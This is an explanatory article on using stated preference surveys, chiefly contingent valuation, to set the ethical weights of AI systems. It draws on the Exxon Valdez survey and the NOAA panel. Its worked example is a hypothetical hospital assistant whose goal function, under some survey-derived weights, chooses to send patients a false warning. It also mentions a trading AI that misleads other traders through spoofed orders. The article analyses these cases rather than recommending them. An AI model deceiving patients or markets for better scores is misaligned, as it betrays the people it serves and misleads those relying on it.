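# Using stated preference surveys to set the ethical values of AI systems

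## What does it mean to set an AI system's ethics by asking people?

Stated preference surveys are questionnaires that describe a situation and ask people what they would choose, pay or vote for. Economists use them to value things that nobody buys or sells. MARBEFES's *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods* (2026) gives better water quality and biodiversity as typical cases. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that the economist Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the idea in 1947 and that the literature held at least 7,500 such studies by 2011.

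Some AI researchers now want to use the same kind of question to set an AI system's ethical values. A system that acts without a person approving each step will sometimes have to trade one good against another, or a good result against a dubious way of reaching it. Someone has to decide beforehand how much each of these counts, and these researchers propose asking the people affected.

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, mention AI systems that face ethical trade-offs, such as a trading program that could mislead other traders about demand by placing large orders and then cancelling them, and a hospital system that has to allocate beds, ventilators or donor organs. On their account, a value ranks options by how desirable they are, and different values rank the same options differently. They imagine a politician deciding whether to approve a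 chemical plant beside a forest. If she cared only about conservation, she would reject it, and if she cared only about jobs, she would approve it with a cheap filter. She cares about both, so she approves it with a good filter and a duty to replant trees. An AI system that faces such a choice also needs a ranking, and its designers need a source for it.

### Choosing the values and building them in

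Making an AI system behave well involves two jobs, which Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) call value setting and value implementation in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*. Value setting means deciding which values a system should serve and which come first when they conflict. Value implementation means encoding those values in the system and checking that it acts on them. Surveys help only with value setting. For example, a hospital board sets a value when it decides that its software must never lie to patients, and engineers implement that value when they get the software to comply and test whether it does. Either job can fail even if the other succeeds, so a system may reliably follow a bad rule or fail to follow a good one.

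In practice, setting values overlaps with building them into a system. Once a system is in use, complaints and unexpected results may lead its developers to reconsider the values they started with. A value also doesn't help much if engineers can't implement it, so the people who set values have to consider what a machine can use. The economists' methods appeal partly because they produce numbers, which a machine can use.

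Many expert committees have written ethical principles for AI. Their guidelines tend to agree on justice, privacy and beneficence, but to disagree on what those principles require when two of them conflict. This disagreement is one reason to ask the public. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević also argue from legitimacy that people may not trust machines that serve goals at odds with their own moral views, and may decline to use them.

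### A hospital assistant

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI assistant to reduce missed appointments. Each missed appointment wastes a slot another patient needed, so fewer people are treated in time. The assistant can do one of three things.

It can send plain reminders. It can overbook, giving out more appointments than there are slots, and tell patients that it does this and that they may have to wait on a busy day. Or it can warn patients that they will lose their place on the waiting list if they fail to turn up. This warning works, but it is false, because the hospital has no such rule.

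| What the assistant does | Patients treated in time, per 1,000 | Does it deceive anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminders | 800 | No |
| Announced overbooking | 830 | No |
| False warning | 860 | Yes |

(The figures are invented too. Assume that they already allow for the longer waits that overbooking causes.)

The false warning gets more patients treated in time, but most readers will feel that this measure leaves something out. An ethical goal function is a way to write down what is missing. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) uses the term for an explicit formula, drawn up by society or its representatives, that scores possible actions by how ethically desirable they are. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), a machine applies such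 a formula by simulating the likely result of each action open to it, scoring each result, and taking the action whose result scores highest.

For the hospital, the simplest such formula is:

score = patients treated in time per 1,000 − *d* × (1 if the action deceives patients, 0 if it does not)

Here *d* is the weight of the deception, counted in timely treatments. If *d* is 20, the false warning scores 840 and still comes first. At 40 it scores 820, below announced overbooking but above plain reminders. Above 60 it comes last. The ranking therefore depends on *d*. The hospital's appointment records can supply the 800, the 830 and the 860, but not *d*. A survey is one way to get it, assuming for now that the deception has a weight of this kind at all.

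Leaving *d* out amounts to setting it at zero. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, similarly states that not putting a value on risks to life "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value". British officials therefore use a standard price for a small change in the risk of a death, which they distinguish from the value of a life, and another for travel time.

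Real proposals have more terms. For an automated vehicle, Gros and colleagues use six attributes (features of an option that may count for or against it): physical harm, psychological harm, the moral responsibility of the person harmed, how much of a full life that person has already had, the legality of the vehicle's action, and harm to the environment. The researchers estimate a weight for each attribute from people's choices.

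Aliman and Kester go further and let every person bring their own weights. Leaving out some detail, their formula is

U = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ · fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

where *Cᵢ* is a group of related, measurable features, *fₙᵢ* is the shape that person *n* gives to its value (each further unit might count for less than the one before, for instance), and *wₙᵢ* is the weight that person *n* puts on it. Each person has a total weight of one to divide up. A patient might put most of it on honesty, and a surgeon with a long waiting list most of it on timely treatment. They do not have to agree with each other about that. They do have to agree on which features may count at all, on how to add the answers up, and on a measure for checking afterwards whether the function has done any good. Aliman and Kester also want society to renew the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections, because moral opinion changes.

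### Outcomes and means

The hospital formula includes both an outcome and a means. Timely treatment is an outcome, a state of affairs that the assistant brings about. The false warning is a means, something the assistant does to get there. Aliman and Kester distinguish the two in their notation. U(s′) depends only on s′, the state of the world after the action, while U(s, a, s′) depends on the state beforehand, the action, and the state afterwards. If an honest text message and a false warning both led to 860 patients being treated in time, and the resulting states were otherwise identical, U(s′) would have to give them the same score, but U(s, a, s′) could score them differently.

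(A designer could slip the lie into the outcome, by counting the number of patients deceived as part of *s′*. But anyone who does this has already decided that the means matters.)

Aliman and Kester base their preference for the fuller function on a psychological theory that people judge an act immoral to the extent that they see someone intentionally damaging someone vulnerable. Such a judgement depends on who acted, what they did and who suffered, so a score for end states alone would miss part of it. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer et al., 2026) uses a similar division into the agent's character, the deed and the consequences. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has done a bad deed with a good consequence, and so has an assistant that lies to patients and gets more of them treated.

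A survey used to set a goal function therefore has to cover means as well as outcomes. If it describes the hospital's options only by how many patients each would help, the answers cannot show what respondents think about lying.

### Saying and doing

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in answer to questions, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices that have real consequences for the person choosing. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. Many commercial AI systems already use revealed preferences, such as music services that suggest songs based on what a listener has played before.

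The same distinction applies when a person delegates a task to an AI agent. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compare writing the agent a description of what one wants with making some choices and letting it infer the rest.

Someone who picks one of two crashes described in a questionnaire is stating a preference, because no crash results from the answer. Researchers sometimes write that such choices "reveal" a preference, which can be misleading. A separate literature studies the preferences of AI models themselves, rather than what people want AI systems to do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, reports on twenty models that had to carry out the tasks they picked.

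One reason to use surveys instead of observing behaviour is that much of what matters to people does not show in what they do. Economists use the term non-use value for the worth people place on something they will never use, such as a wilderness they do not plan to visit. Johnston and colleagues note that stated preference methods are the only available way to estimate it. Moral concern is often similar. Someone who will never be a patient at a particular hospital may still object to it lying to patients, and nothing that person buys or does will show the objection.

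Surveys can also cover conditions that do not yet exist, as Johnston and colleagues point out. For example, if no hospital has yet let software choose between honesty and shorter waiting times, there is no record of how patients respond to such software.

Researchers can also use surveys to ask about choices that would be wrong to stage. They can ask drivers whom they would spare if their brakes failed, without cutting anyone's brakes, and ask sick people whether they would mind being lied to, without lying to them.

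### What people want and what they think right

A question about the hospital can be personal, asking patients what they want for themselves ("Would you like to receive this warning?"), or moral, asking them to judge what is right for everyone ("Should the hospital send this warning to its patients?"). What a patient wants may well differ from what they think is right. A patient who has waited months for a scan might be glad if the assistant frightened other people into keeping their appointments, yet still think the hospital shouldn't do it.

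Automated vehicles are the standard example of a gap between what people want for themselves and what they recommend for everyone. According to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, people who buy one for their own use are likely to have more self-serving preferences about whom it should protect than those they recommend for vehicles in general. A survey meant to set a rule for all vehicles has to make clear which of the two preferences respondents should give. Gros and colleagues treat their respondents as "moral representatives of society" and ask them to pick the outcome they find more appropriate.

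Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević would collect people's moral intuitions instead of their personal preferences, which they consider the wrong basis for an AI system's ethics. By moral intuitions they mean judgements of right and wrong that a person makes quickly and effortlessly and holds with confidence. They expect people who take a moral point of view to look for solutions that others can also accept.

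Even a survey of moral judgements only establishes what people judge to be right. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), an early statement of the goal-function idea, says explicitly that its framework identifies what a society should want an agent to do given that society's own goals, and does not address what the agent ought to do. There is also no agreement on whether to follow people's reported judgements, their conduct, or the views they would reach after reflection.

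### How to ask, and whom

The methods fall into three families. The first uses money. In contingent valuation, respondents say what they would pay for a described change, or whether they would vote for it at a stated cost. The hospital might ask whether people would accept a slightly higher tax to get the same number of patients treated without the lie. The second family uses choices and rankings. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, such as 860 patients treated with a false warning or 830 without, and researchers infer from the answers how much weight respondents give each attribute. The third family uses votes. People state which action or rule they favour, and an agreed procedure combines their answers into one decision. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) considers this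 approach for cars whose brakes fail and for setting priorities in kidney exchanges.

Choosing whom to ask is itself a decision about values. The candidates are usually called stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses a system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. At the hospital, they include the patients who get the messages, the patients further down the list who gain from the freed slots, the receptionists who will take the calls when the truth comes out, the managers, and the taxpayers who fund it. *Goodness behind a wheel* mentions a wider mixture for traffic, combining lay people's intuitions with the judgement of ethicists and policymakers and the practical knowledge of engineers and drivers. Aliman and Kester would also accept a representative group of experts from several fields, including the legislature, in place of everybody. The experts would draw up the function that they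 think society as a whole would have produced.

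## How does contingent valuation turn an answer about money into an ethical weight?

To get an ethical weight from contingent valuation, the hospital needs to know how much people would pay to stop the assistant from lying to patients and how much they would pay to have a few more patients treated in time. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the deception's weight, measured in patients, which is *d* in the hospital's formula. The hard part is getting meaningful sums, a problem economists have worked on since the 1940s, mostly to value nature.

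### Valuing what nobody buys

Four years before Ciriacy-Wantrup's proposal, the economist Bowen concluded that a survey could stand in for a vote on public goods, as Carson recounts in *Contingent Valuation* (2012). A public good, such as clean air, is one that everyone nearby gets if anyone does. Bowen thought that polling a well-chosen sample might even be more accurate than a general vote in which some people stay home.

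Few economists outside environmental policy paid much attention to contingent valuation until 24 March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Alaska and the federal government prepared to claim damages. Fishermen could prove their losses from the market price of fish, but most of the Americans who cared about the spill had never been to the Sound and never would. They had lost non-use value, which the economists in this dispute called passive-use value. In the same year a federal appeals court ruled, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that polluters could owe compensation for it.

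A lot of money depended on this. Carson cites an estimate of $4 million for the recreation days lost in the Sound, whereas he and his colleagues put the non-use loss at about $3 billion.

That second figure came from a survey that Alaska paid for. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) reported it to the state's attorney general, and a later article, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), explains the method.

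### The Exxon Valdez survey, step by step

The researchers first had to describe what respondents would be paying for. Nobody could undo the spill, so the researchers offered a programme to prevent another. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and contain any oil that leaked. Interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interview describing the Sound, the damage and the programme, with maps and photographs. They told respondents that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but that it threatened no species with extinction and that the bird populations should recover within three to five years. The team spent 18 months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys, partly to find out what people misunderstood.

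The researchers also had to specify who would pay and how. In the scenario, the oil companies and households would pay a special tax, with each household paying once. The researchers had considered a rise in oil prices instead, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices unstable, which might have distorted the answers. A compulsory tax also prevents people from approving of the programme and leaving others to fund it, as they could if payment were voluntary.

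Interviewers then read out some common reasons for voting against the programme, so that people would feel free to say no. They gave each respondent one of four prices, assigned at random, and asked whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household that much. Random assignment should have made the four groups alike in other respects, so the fall in support as the price rose shows how demand depends on price.

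| One-time tax per household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

With a single price and a compulsory tax, respondents can do no better than vote yes if the programme is worth the price to them and no if it isn't. Carson adds the condition that respondents must believe the government may take their answers into account, which economists call consequentiality.

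Interviewers followed up with a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. The second answer narrows down what each person would pay, but it is less reliable than the first. Someone who accepted $30 and is then asked for $60 may suspect that the government would waste the extra money, while someone who refused $30 and is then asked for $10 may suspect that the lower price would buy a worse programme. Interviewers also asked people why they had voted as they did and whether they thought the programme would work. Those who supported it only weakly could change their vote.

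The last step is to estimate what households would pay. A respondent who accepts $30 and refuses $60 would pay something in between. Carson and colleagues first used the most cautious method, which counts each person at the bottom of their range, and got a mean of $53.60 per household. They also fitted a smooth curve to the votes, which gave a median of about $30, the tax at which half of the households would vote yes. The mean from such a curve was $97, or $79 when they allowed for a group of people who would pay nothing.

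The 1992 report multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion. The cautious mean would have given $4.87 billion, and the $79 mean $7.19 billion. All three totals come from the same votes, so the choice of statistic alone could more than double the damages. Exxon settled for $1 billion, in addition to the more than $2 billion it spent on spill response and restoration.

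Protest answers also affected the result. About 18% of respondents objected, before being asked for their reasons, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the whole programme. A no vote from such a person is weak evidence of what the Sound is worth to them. When the researchers adjusted for these objections, the median rose from $30 to $37.

### What the NOAA panel recommended

Exxon sponsored research that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable, and presented it at a conference. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that had to write the rules on damages from oil spills, then asked a panel of five economists and a survey researcher whether it could use the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that a well-conducted study could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the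 starting point of a judicial process".

Much of the panel's advice matched what the Alaska team had already done. The panel recommended drawing a random sample of the population, interviewing people in person, pretesting the questionnaire carefully and asking respondents to vote on a stated price. It distrusted open questions such as "What is the most you would pay?", because people are rarely asked to price a public good and because anyone who cares about the cause can name a huge sum without having to pay it. It also recommended letting respondents decline to vote and asking everyone for their reasons.

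The panel also wanted researchers to remind respondents, just before the vote, of comparable places that the spill had not damaged and of other things they could do with the money. A household that would pay $50 to prevent one spill would probably not pay $50 for every proposed environmental programme. Until the government had built up a set of reliable reference surveys, the panel thought the designers of each new survey should have to prove that it worked.

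Two of the recommendations need more thought when the aim is an ethical weight. The panel asked researchers to choose the option that gives the lower payment whenever a choice is unclear, since people tend to promise more than they pay. This makes sense in a lawsuit because it protects the defendant from an inflated claim. But an ethical weight is a ratio, so it is unclear which figure it would be cautious to underestimate. A low figure for honesty makes the hospital's assistant more likely to lie, while a low figure for timely treatment makes it less likely to.

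The other recommendation is to test for scope, meaning that people should be willing to pay more for a larger benefit. The panel was struck by a study by Desvousges and colleagues in which people would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Defenders of the method replied that the questionnaire had described the first number as much less than 1% of all the birds and the second as about 2%, so respondents may have thought them nearly the same. Even so, the panel would judge a survey unreliable if its answers varied too little with the size of the damage. The hospital needs this test because if people would pay the same sum for ten more timely treatments as for a hundred, the price of one treatment depends on which number the researcher mentioned.

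The panel also passed on a more encouraging finding from market research, that surveys are better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. An AI system needs only relative values. If people overstate what they would pay for honesty and for treatment by the same factor, the factor cancels out when the hospital divides one by the other. (Whether they do overstate both equally is another matter.)

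### Paying for a gain and accepting a loss

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to obtain a change. Willingness to accept is the least money that would compensate them for going without it, or for putting up with something bad. People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

One reason for the gap is that people's means limit what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Carson explains that the gap also depends on substitutes. A modest sum will compensate people who can easily buy something that makes up for the loss, but even a large sum may not be enough if nothing on sale comes close. Another explanation is psychological. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Carson cites a review by Horowitz and McConnell that found gaps of similar size in surveys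 and in market-based tests, so the gap is not just a product of the survey method.

The choice between asking about willingness to pay and willingness to accept depends on what people are already entitled to. Alaska's lawyers were claiming damages for something the public had already lost, so in theory the right measure was willingness to accept, but the researchers asked about willingness to pay. People tend to find it implausible that anyone would pay them to give up a public good, since they don't think it is theirs to sell. The panel agreed with the researchers' choice because it expected people to exaggerate the compensation they would need.

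The hospital faces the same decision. It should ask what patients would pay for honesty if they have to buy it, or what would compensate them for losing it if they are already entitled to it. Entitlement seems closer to how most people think of hospitals. By choosing the question, the designers take a moral position on whether patients are entitled to honesty.

### The hospital's levy

Researchers have long used contingent valuation for things other than nature. Carson mentions a study that compared what Pennsylvania households would pay for further imprisonment of serious young offenders with what they would pay for a rehabilitation programme. A survey about honest hospital software would be fairly similar.

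Suppose the hospital proposes to ban false warnings and instead pay staff to telephone patients before their appointments, so that 860 patients per 1,000 would still be treated in time. A one-time levy on every household in the district would fund this for a year. The questionnaire has to state that the number of patients treated would stay the same. Otherwise respondents may assume that some patients would miss treatment because of the ban and offer to pay less, and the hospital would then count those patients twice in its formula.

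Each respondent hears one of four prices, assigned at random. In these invented data, 80% vote yes at $5, 60% at $20, 35% at $50 and 15% at $100. Since the groups should be alike, an estimated 20% of people would pay $5 but not $20. The cautious method treats each of them as willing to pay only $5.

| Highest price accepted | Share of people | Counted at | Adds to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $0 | $0 |
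| $5 | 20% | $5 | $1 |
| $20 | 25% | $20 | $5 |
| $50 | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| $100 | 15% | $100 | $15 |

The mean is therefore at least

5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.15 = $31.

It is a lower bound because someone who would pay $49 counts as $20, and someone who would pay $500 counts as $100.

To estimate the median, the hospital can fit a logit curve, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no answers:

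P(yes at price *p*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *bp*)))

Here *a* reflects how much support the ban would have if it were free, and *b* how quickly support falls as the price rises. Half of people vote yes when *a* − *bp* equals zero, so the median willingness to pay is *a*/*b*. If the same number of people were asked about each price, the best fit is *a* ≈ 1.21 and *b* ≈ 0.032, which gives a median of roughly $38. That agrees with the raw votes, in which a majority accepts $20 and a minority accepts $50.

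A second survey asks the same population about a different levy, which would get ten more patients per 1,000 treated in time over the same year. Suppose the cautious method gives $15.50 for this, or $1.55 for each additional patient. Then

*d* = 31 / 1.55 = 20,

and the ban on false warnings is worth as much to respondents as 20 timely treatments per 1,000 patients. (The hospital has to use the same statistic for both sums. Dividing the $38 median by a cautious mean would make honesty look more valuable than it is on either measure.)

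The machine would use this ratio. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest ethical goal function as a weighted sum, like the hospital's formula. With the hospital's weights in dollars, the false warning scores 1.55 × 860 − 31 = 1,302, announced overbooking 1,286.50 and plain reminders 1,240. Dividing each score by 1.55 gives 840, 830 and 800. The order stays the same because only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, so the assistant doesn't need dollar values.

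On these figures the assistant sends the false warning, even though 80% of respondents would have paid $5 to ban it. The warning gets 30 more patients treated than overbooking does, and respondents, judging by their payments, valued the ban at only 20. Nobody asked them directly whether they would accept a lie to get 30 more patients treated. The hospital inferred that they would from two separate payments, assuming that each additional patient is worth the same $1.55. If people valued the second ten patients less than the first ten, it would take more than 20 patients to match the value of the ban.

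The result also depends on the researchers' decisions. Suppose they treat honesty as something patients already have, and find that people would want an average of $62 to put up with a year of false warnings. The weight doubles to 40, the false warning drops to 820, and the assistant announces overbooking instead. Protest answers matter less in this example. Even if everyone who refused $5 did so because they thought the hospital should stop lying at its own expense, leaving them out would raise the mean only to $38.75 and the weight to 25, so the assistant would still lie.

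There is also a prior objection, that some people may refuse on principle to put a price on honesty.

### What people would pay for in an AI system

A few studies have measured what people would pay for ethically relevant features of AI products. In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) surveyed more than 1,000 people in Germany, who chose between personal AI assistants that differed in several features. According to a summary from the Technical University of Munich, respondents valued assistants that could explain themselves, but minor costs offset that value, and they hardly cared about energy efficiency.

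Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that a Japanese team used a similar design with 833 adults. The assistants differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy consumption. Transparency had the greatest effect on people's choices, ahead of cost. This seems more favourable to explanation than the German result, but an attribute's importance in such a survey also depends on the range it covers. For example, monthly cost will seem unimportant if the assistants all cost nearly the same.

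Both studies are technically choice experiments with cost as an attribute, not contingent valuations. They also measure what buyers want for themselves, which may differ from what the same people think a hospital owes its patients.

So far, no AI system seems to have ethical weights derived from a contingent valuation survey. The nearest case is the goal function for automated vehicles that Gros and colleagues estimated from the choices of 89 Dutch university students. None of the six attributes was a price, so the ratios between the weights come directly from choices between traffic outcomes.

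## Can a sum of money measure a moral value?

The hospital's weight of 20 comes from dividing $31 by $1.55, so it is only as reliable as those two sums. Critics of contingent valuation doubt that such sums measure how much people value honesty or timely treatment. People may offer about the same amount however much good it would do, and some refuse to name a price. Asking for a price may also lead people to answer as buyers when the hospital needs their judgement as citizens, and the rich can pay more than the poor.

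### Paying the same for more

The bird study that struck the NOAA panel began with a newspaper article reporting that more birds had died in waste-oil ponds in central North America than in the Exxon Valdez spill. With money from Exxon, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in two malls what they would pay, through higher prices, to cover such ponds with wire nets (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). The 1,205 participants offered essentially the same amount whether they read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Desvousges later wrote that this surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion survey compared a programme against small oil spills with one against all spills, and gave similar results.

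*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) offers an explanation for answers of this kind. As summarised in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?* (Nickerson, 1995), it is that people state what they would pay for a sense of moral satisfaction. Someone who gives $30 to save birds may feel about as good about it whether the gift saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. If the hospital's respondents answered this way, the $31 would be what they would pay to feel they had stood up for honesty, and the $15.50 what they would pay to feel they had helped the sick, so the ratio of the two amounts would not measure how many patients honesty is worth.

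The form of payment seems to matter. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, an article in *Psychological Science*, tested whether stated payments are more like contributions than purchases. A psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the question described the payment as a tax. So the hospital's compulsory levy may be less open to this objection than an appeal for donations.

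Carson and others think the study's numbers sounded too alike as shares of all the birds. He reports that Hanemann repeated the study in the same kind of setting, told one group that 1% of the birds were at risk and another group that 10% were, and found a sizeable difference in what people would pay. Carson had also found 30 earlier tests in which the amount people would pay depended on the size of what was on offer. In two large surveys with personal interviews, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme.

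These results refute the claim that contingent valuation can never detect scope, but they don't show how often it fails. Boyle, who worked on the bird study, wrote in a 2010 foreword to Desvousges and colleagues that showing sensitivity to scope was still difficult. Carson says surveys tend to have trouble when they ask about very small risks or about programmes that do several things at once. He also points out that payments need not rise in proportion to the amount of the good, because people may care less about each further unit or doubt that the government can deliver a very large programme.

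The hospital's survey needs to do more than pass the scope test. Suppose it had offered 20 more timely treatments instead of 10, and people would pay $20 instead of $15.50. With a large enough sample, the survey would pass. But each treatment would now be worth $1, so the deception would weigh 31 and the false warning would score 829, one point below announced overbooking. The hospital should therefore ask people to value timely treatment for 30 more patients, the actual difference between those two options.

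The scope test checks whether people would pay more for a larger amount of a good, but it is less clear what the test should require of an answer about honesty. Someone who would pay as much to stop a hospital from giving a hundred false warnings as to stop it from giving a thousand may have ignored the number, or may think it matters only whether the hospital lies at all.

### Refusing to name a price

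An answer of zero dollars can mean that a person doesn't care about the good, or that they object to the question. Economists call the second kind a protest answer and usually identify it by asking people for their reasons. In the bird study, the researchers treated a zero as a protest if the person said, for instance, that their household should not have to pay, that the nets would not work, or that they could not put a dollar figure on the birds. They also treated it as a protest if the person wrote in that the oil companies should pay.

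By these criteria, 95 of the 1,205 respondents gave protest zeros and 146 gave real ones. The researchers left out the protest zeros, including any given because the polluter should pay. They also left out 206 people who gave no number and 49 whose sums looked too large or distorted the results, which brought the exclusions to 29% of the sample. They did not use people's reasons to exclude any positive sums, so someone who offered $50 because they misunderstood the programme could stay in.

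Desvousges and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear standard for cleaning data in this way. They mention a Grand Canyon study that excluded about 10% of its answers and a study of another oil spill that excluded about 40%. Yes-or-no surveys seem to lose far fewer answers, and the researchers' own lost only 2%. But most such surveys don't ask people for their reasons, so a protester's no counts as an ordinary no.

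Some protests are about facts, such as whether the nets would work, and others are moral judgements. A patient who says "The hospital has no business lying to me, and I won't pay it to stop" has given the hospital the moral view it wanted to learn, but the analyst will exclude the answer as a protest. People who think honesty should not be bought or sold are the most likely to answer this way, so the analyst tends to exclude those with the firmest moral objections.

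Counting such people at zero is no better, because it assumes that they don't mind the lie. Dropping them assumes that they mind it as much as the average of everyone else. In the hospital's survey, 20% of people refused even the $5 levy. Suppose they all did so in protest, and that they actually care as much as the people who accepted $100:

| How the analyst treats the 20% | Mean payment | Weight of the deception | What the assistant does |
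|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them at $0 | $31 | 20 | False warning |
| Drops them | $38.75 | 25 | False warning |
| Counts them at $100 | $51 | 33 | Announced overbooking |

A careful analyst would not use the last row, since these people never agreed to pay anything. An economist could fairly say that the survey measures an exchange and that people who reject the exchange have no rate to report, which is a good reason to leave them out of the average. But the hospital wants to know what people find acceptable, so it should at least report how many refused, and why, alongside the weight.

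### Buyers and citizens

Even people who are willing to name a price may be answering the wrong question. The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes consumers' values, which concern a person's own satisfaction, from citizens' values, which people share as members of a community and which may emerge when they talk to each other. *The Disvalue of 'Contingent Valuation' and the Problem of the 'Expectation Gap'* (Westra, 2000) discusses his view. Whether a public hospital may lie looks like a question for citizens. They normally settle such questions by argument, and being willing to pay more doesn't make a person's argument any better.

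A person can rationally answer differently in the two roles. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, even people who care about equality will choose selfishly within a given set of rules, because one person's choice hardly affects the overall distribution. If the same people could set the rules, they might give up some of their prosperity for a more equal society.

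Defenders of contingent valuation can reply that it doesn't ask people to buy anything for themselves. Carson describes a good survey as resembling a ballot on a public programme and giving respondents the same incentives. Most of the Americans who voted on the Exxon Valdez programme had never seen the Sound, so they can hardly have been thinking of their own visits there. This seems a fair reply to the charge that respondents can *only* answer as consumers, but the analyst can't tell whether a given respondent did. A woman who votes for the hospital's ban at $50 may want honest messages for herself or may think that everyone is owed them, and her vote counts the same either way.

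Westra thinks even citizens' values are not enough. Writing about environmental hazards, she argues that a survey of local people leaves out others whom the hazard will reach, that a majority may accept risks that fall on a minority, and that people often lack the information or freedom to give real consent. A town with a single employer may accept a dangerous plant because the alternative is no work. She also thinks some harms are wrong even if the victim agrees, as when people sell themselves into slavery. She says contingent valuation lends "a spurious air of respectability and legitimacy" to such practices.

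Only part of this is an objection to money in particular. A survey can sample a whole country, as the Exxon Valdez survey did, and a vote without prices can also leave people out or override a minority. Westra accepts that these are general problems of democracy, though she thinks contingent valuation makes them worse. Her point about minorities applies to the hospital. If the people who miss appointments are mostly those who can't get time off work, the other taxpayers could outvote them and let the assistant frighten them, and no statistic computed from the taxpayers' payments would reveal this.

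### Whose money counts

People with more money can pay more to support the same moral conviction. Suppose a cleaner and a lawyer both answer the hospital's two surveys and care equally about getting patients treated in time. The lawyer earns ten times as much as the cleaner and would pay ten times as much for each treatment.

| | Yearly income | Would pay to ban false warnings | Would pay per timely treatment | Weight of the deception |
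|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | $20,000 | $30 | $0.50 | 60 |
| Lawyer | $200,000 | $50 | $5.00 | 10 |
| Both, adding the money | | $80 | $5.50 | 14.5 |

Measured in patients, the cleaner objects to the deception six times as much as the lawyer does. If their views counted equally, the average weight would be 35 and the assistant would announce overbooking. Adding up the money first gives a weight of 14.5, so the assistant would lie.

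The arithmetic is the same for any number of people. If person *i* would pay *hᵢ* for honesty and *tᵢ* for one treatment, that person's own weight is *dᵢ* = *hᵢ*/*tᵢ*, and the combined weight is

*d* = Σ*hᵢ* / Σ*tᵢ* = Σ (*tᵢ* / Σ*tⱼ*) · *dᵢ*

Each person's view counts in proportion to what they would pay for a treatment, so the lawyer's counts ten times as much as the cleaner's. (If the two had the same *dᵢ*, the difference in income would not matter at all. It matters when rich and poor disagree.)

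How serious this is depends on the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the percentage by which a payment rises when income rises by 1%. The example assumes an elasticity of one for treatment. Carson expects the income elasticity of willingness to pay to be considerably smaller than the income elasticity of demand, which economists use to define a luxury. At an elasticity of 0.5, the lawyer would pay only about three times as much as the cleaner for a treatment. If she still weighed the deception at 10, the combined weight would be about 22, and the assistant would still lie.

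The hospital could instead work out each person's ratio and average the ratios, so that everyone counts once. This would need more data, because the hospital can't calculate a person's ratio from one yes or no at one price. It would also be a moral choice. Manski notes that each way of combining preferences embodies a view about equity, and that includes adding up the money.

### Trading people against people

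Health economists can ask people about relative value without mentioning money. In a person trade-off, the researcher describes two programmes that help different groups and asks how many people the second would have to help to be as good as the first. If someone thinks curing 10 people of one illness is as good as curing 40 of another, each cure of the first illness counts four times as much to that person.

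The hospital could ask: "One programme would get 20 more patients treated in time. Another would spare some patients a false warning. How many would it have to spare to be equally worthwhile?" The researcher can suggest a number and adjust it until the respondent finds the two programmes equally good. If the answer is 500, each false warning counts as much as 20/500 = 0.04 timely treatments. If the assistant sends the warning to all 1,000 patients, *d* is 1,000 × 0.04 = 40, and the assistant should announce overbooking instead.

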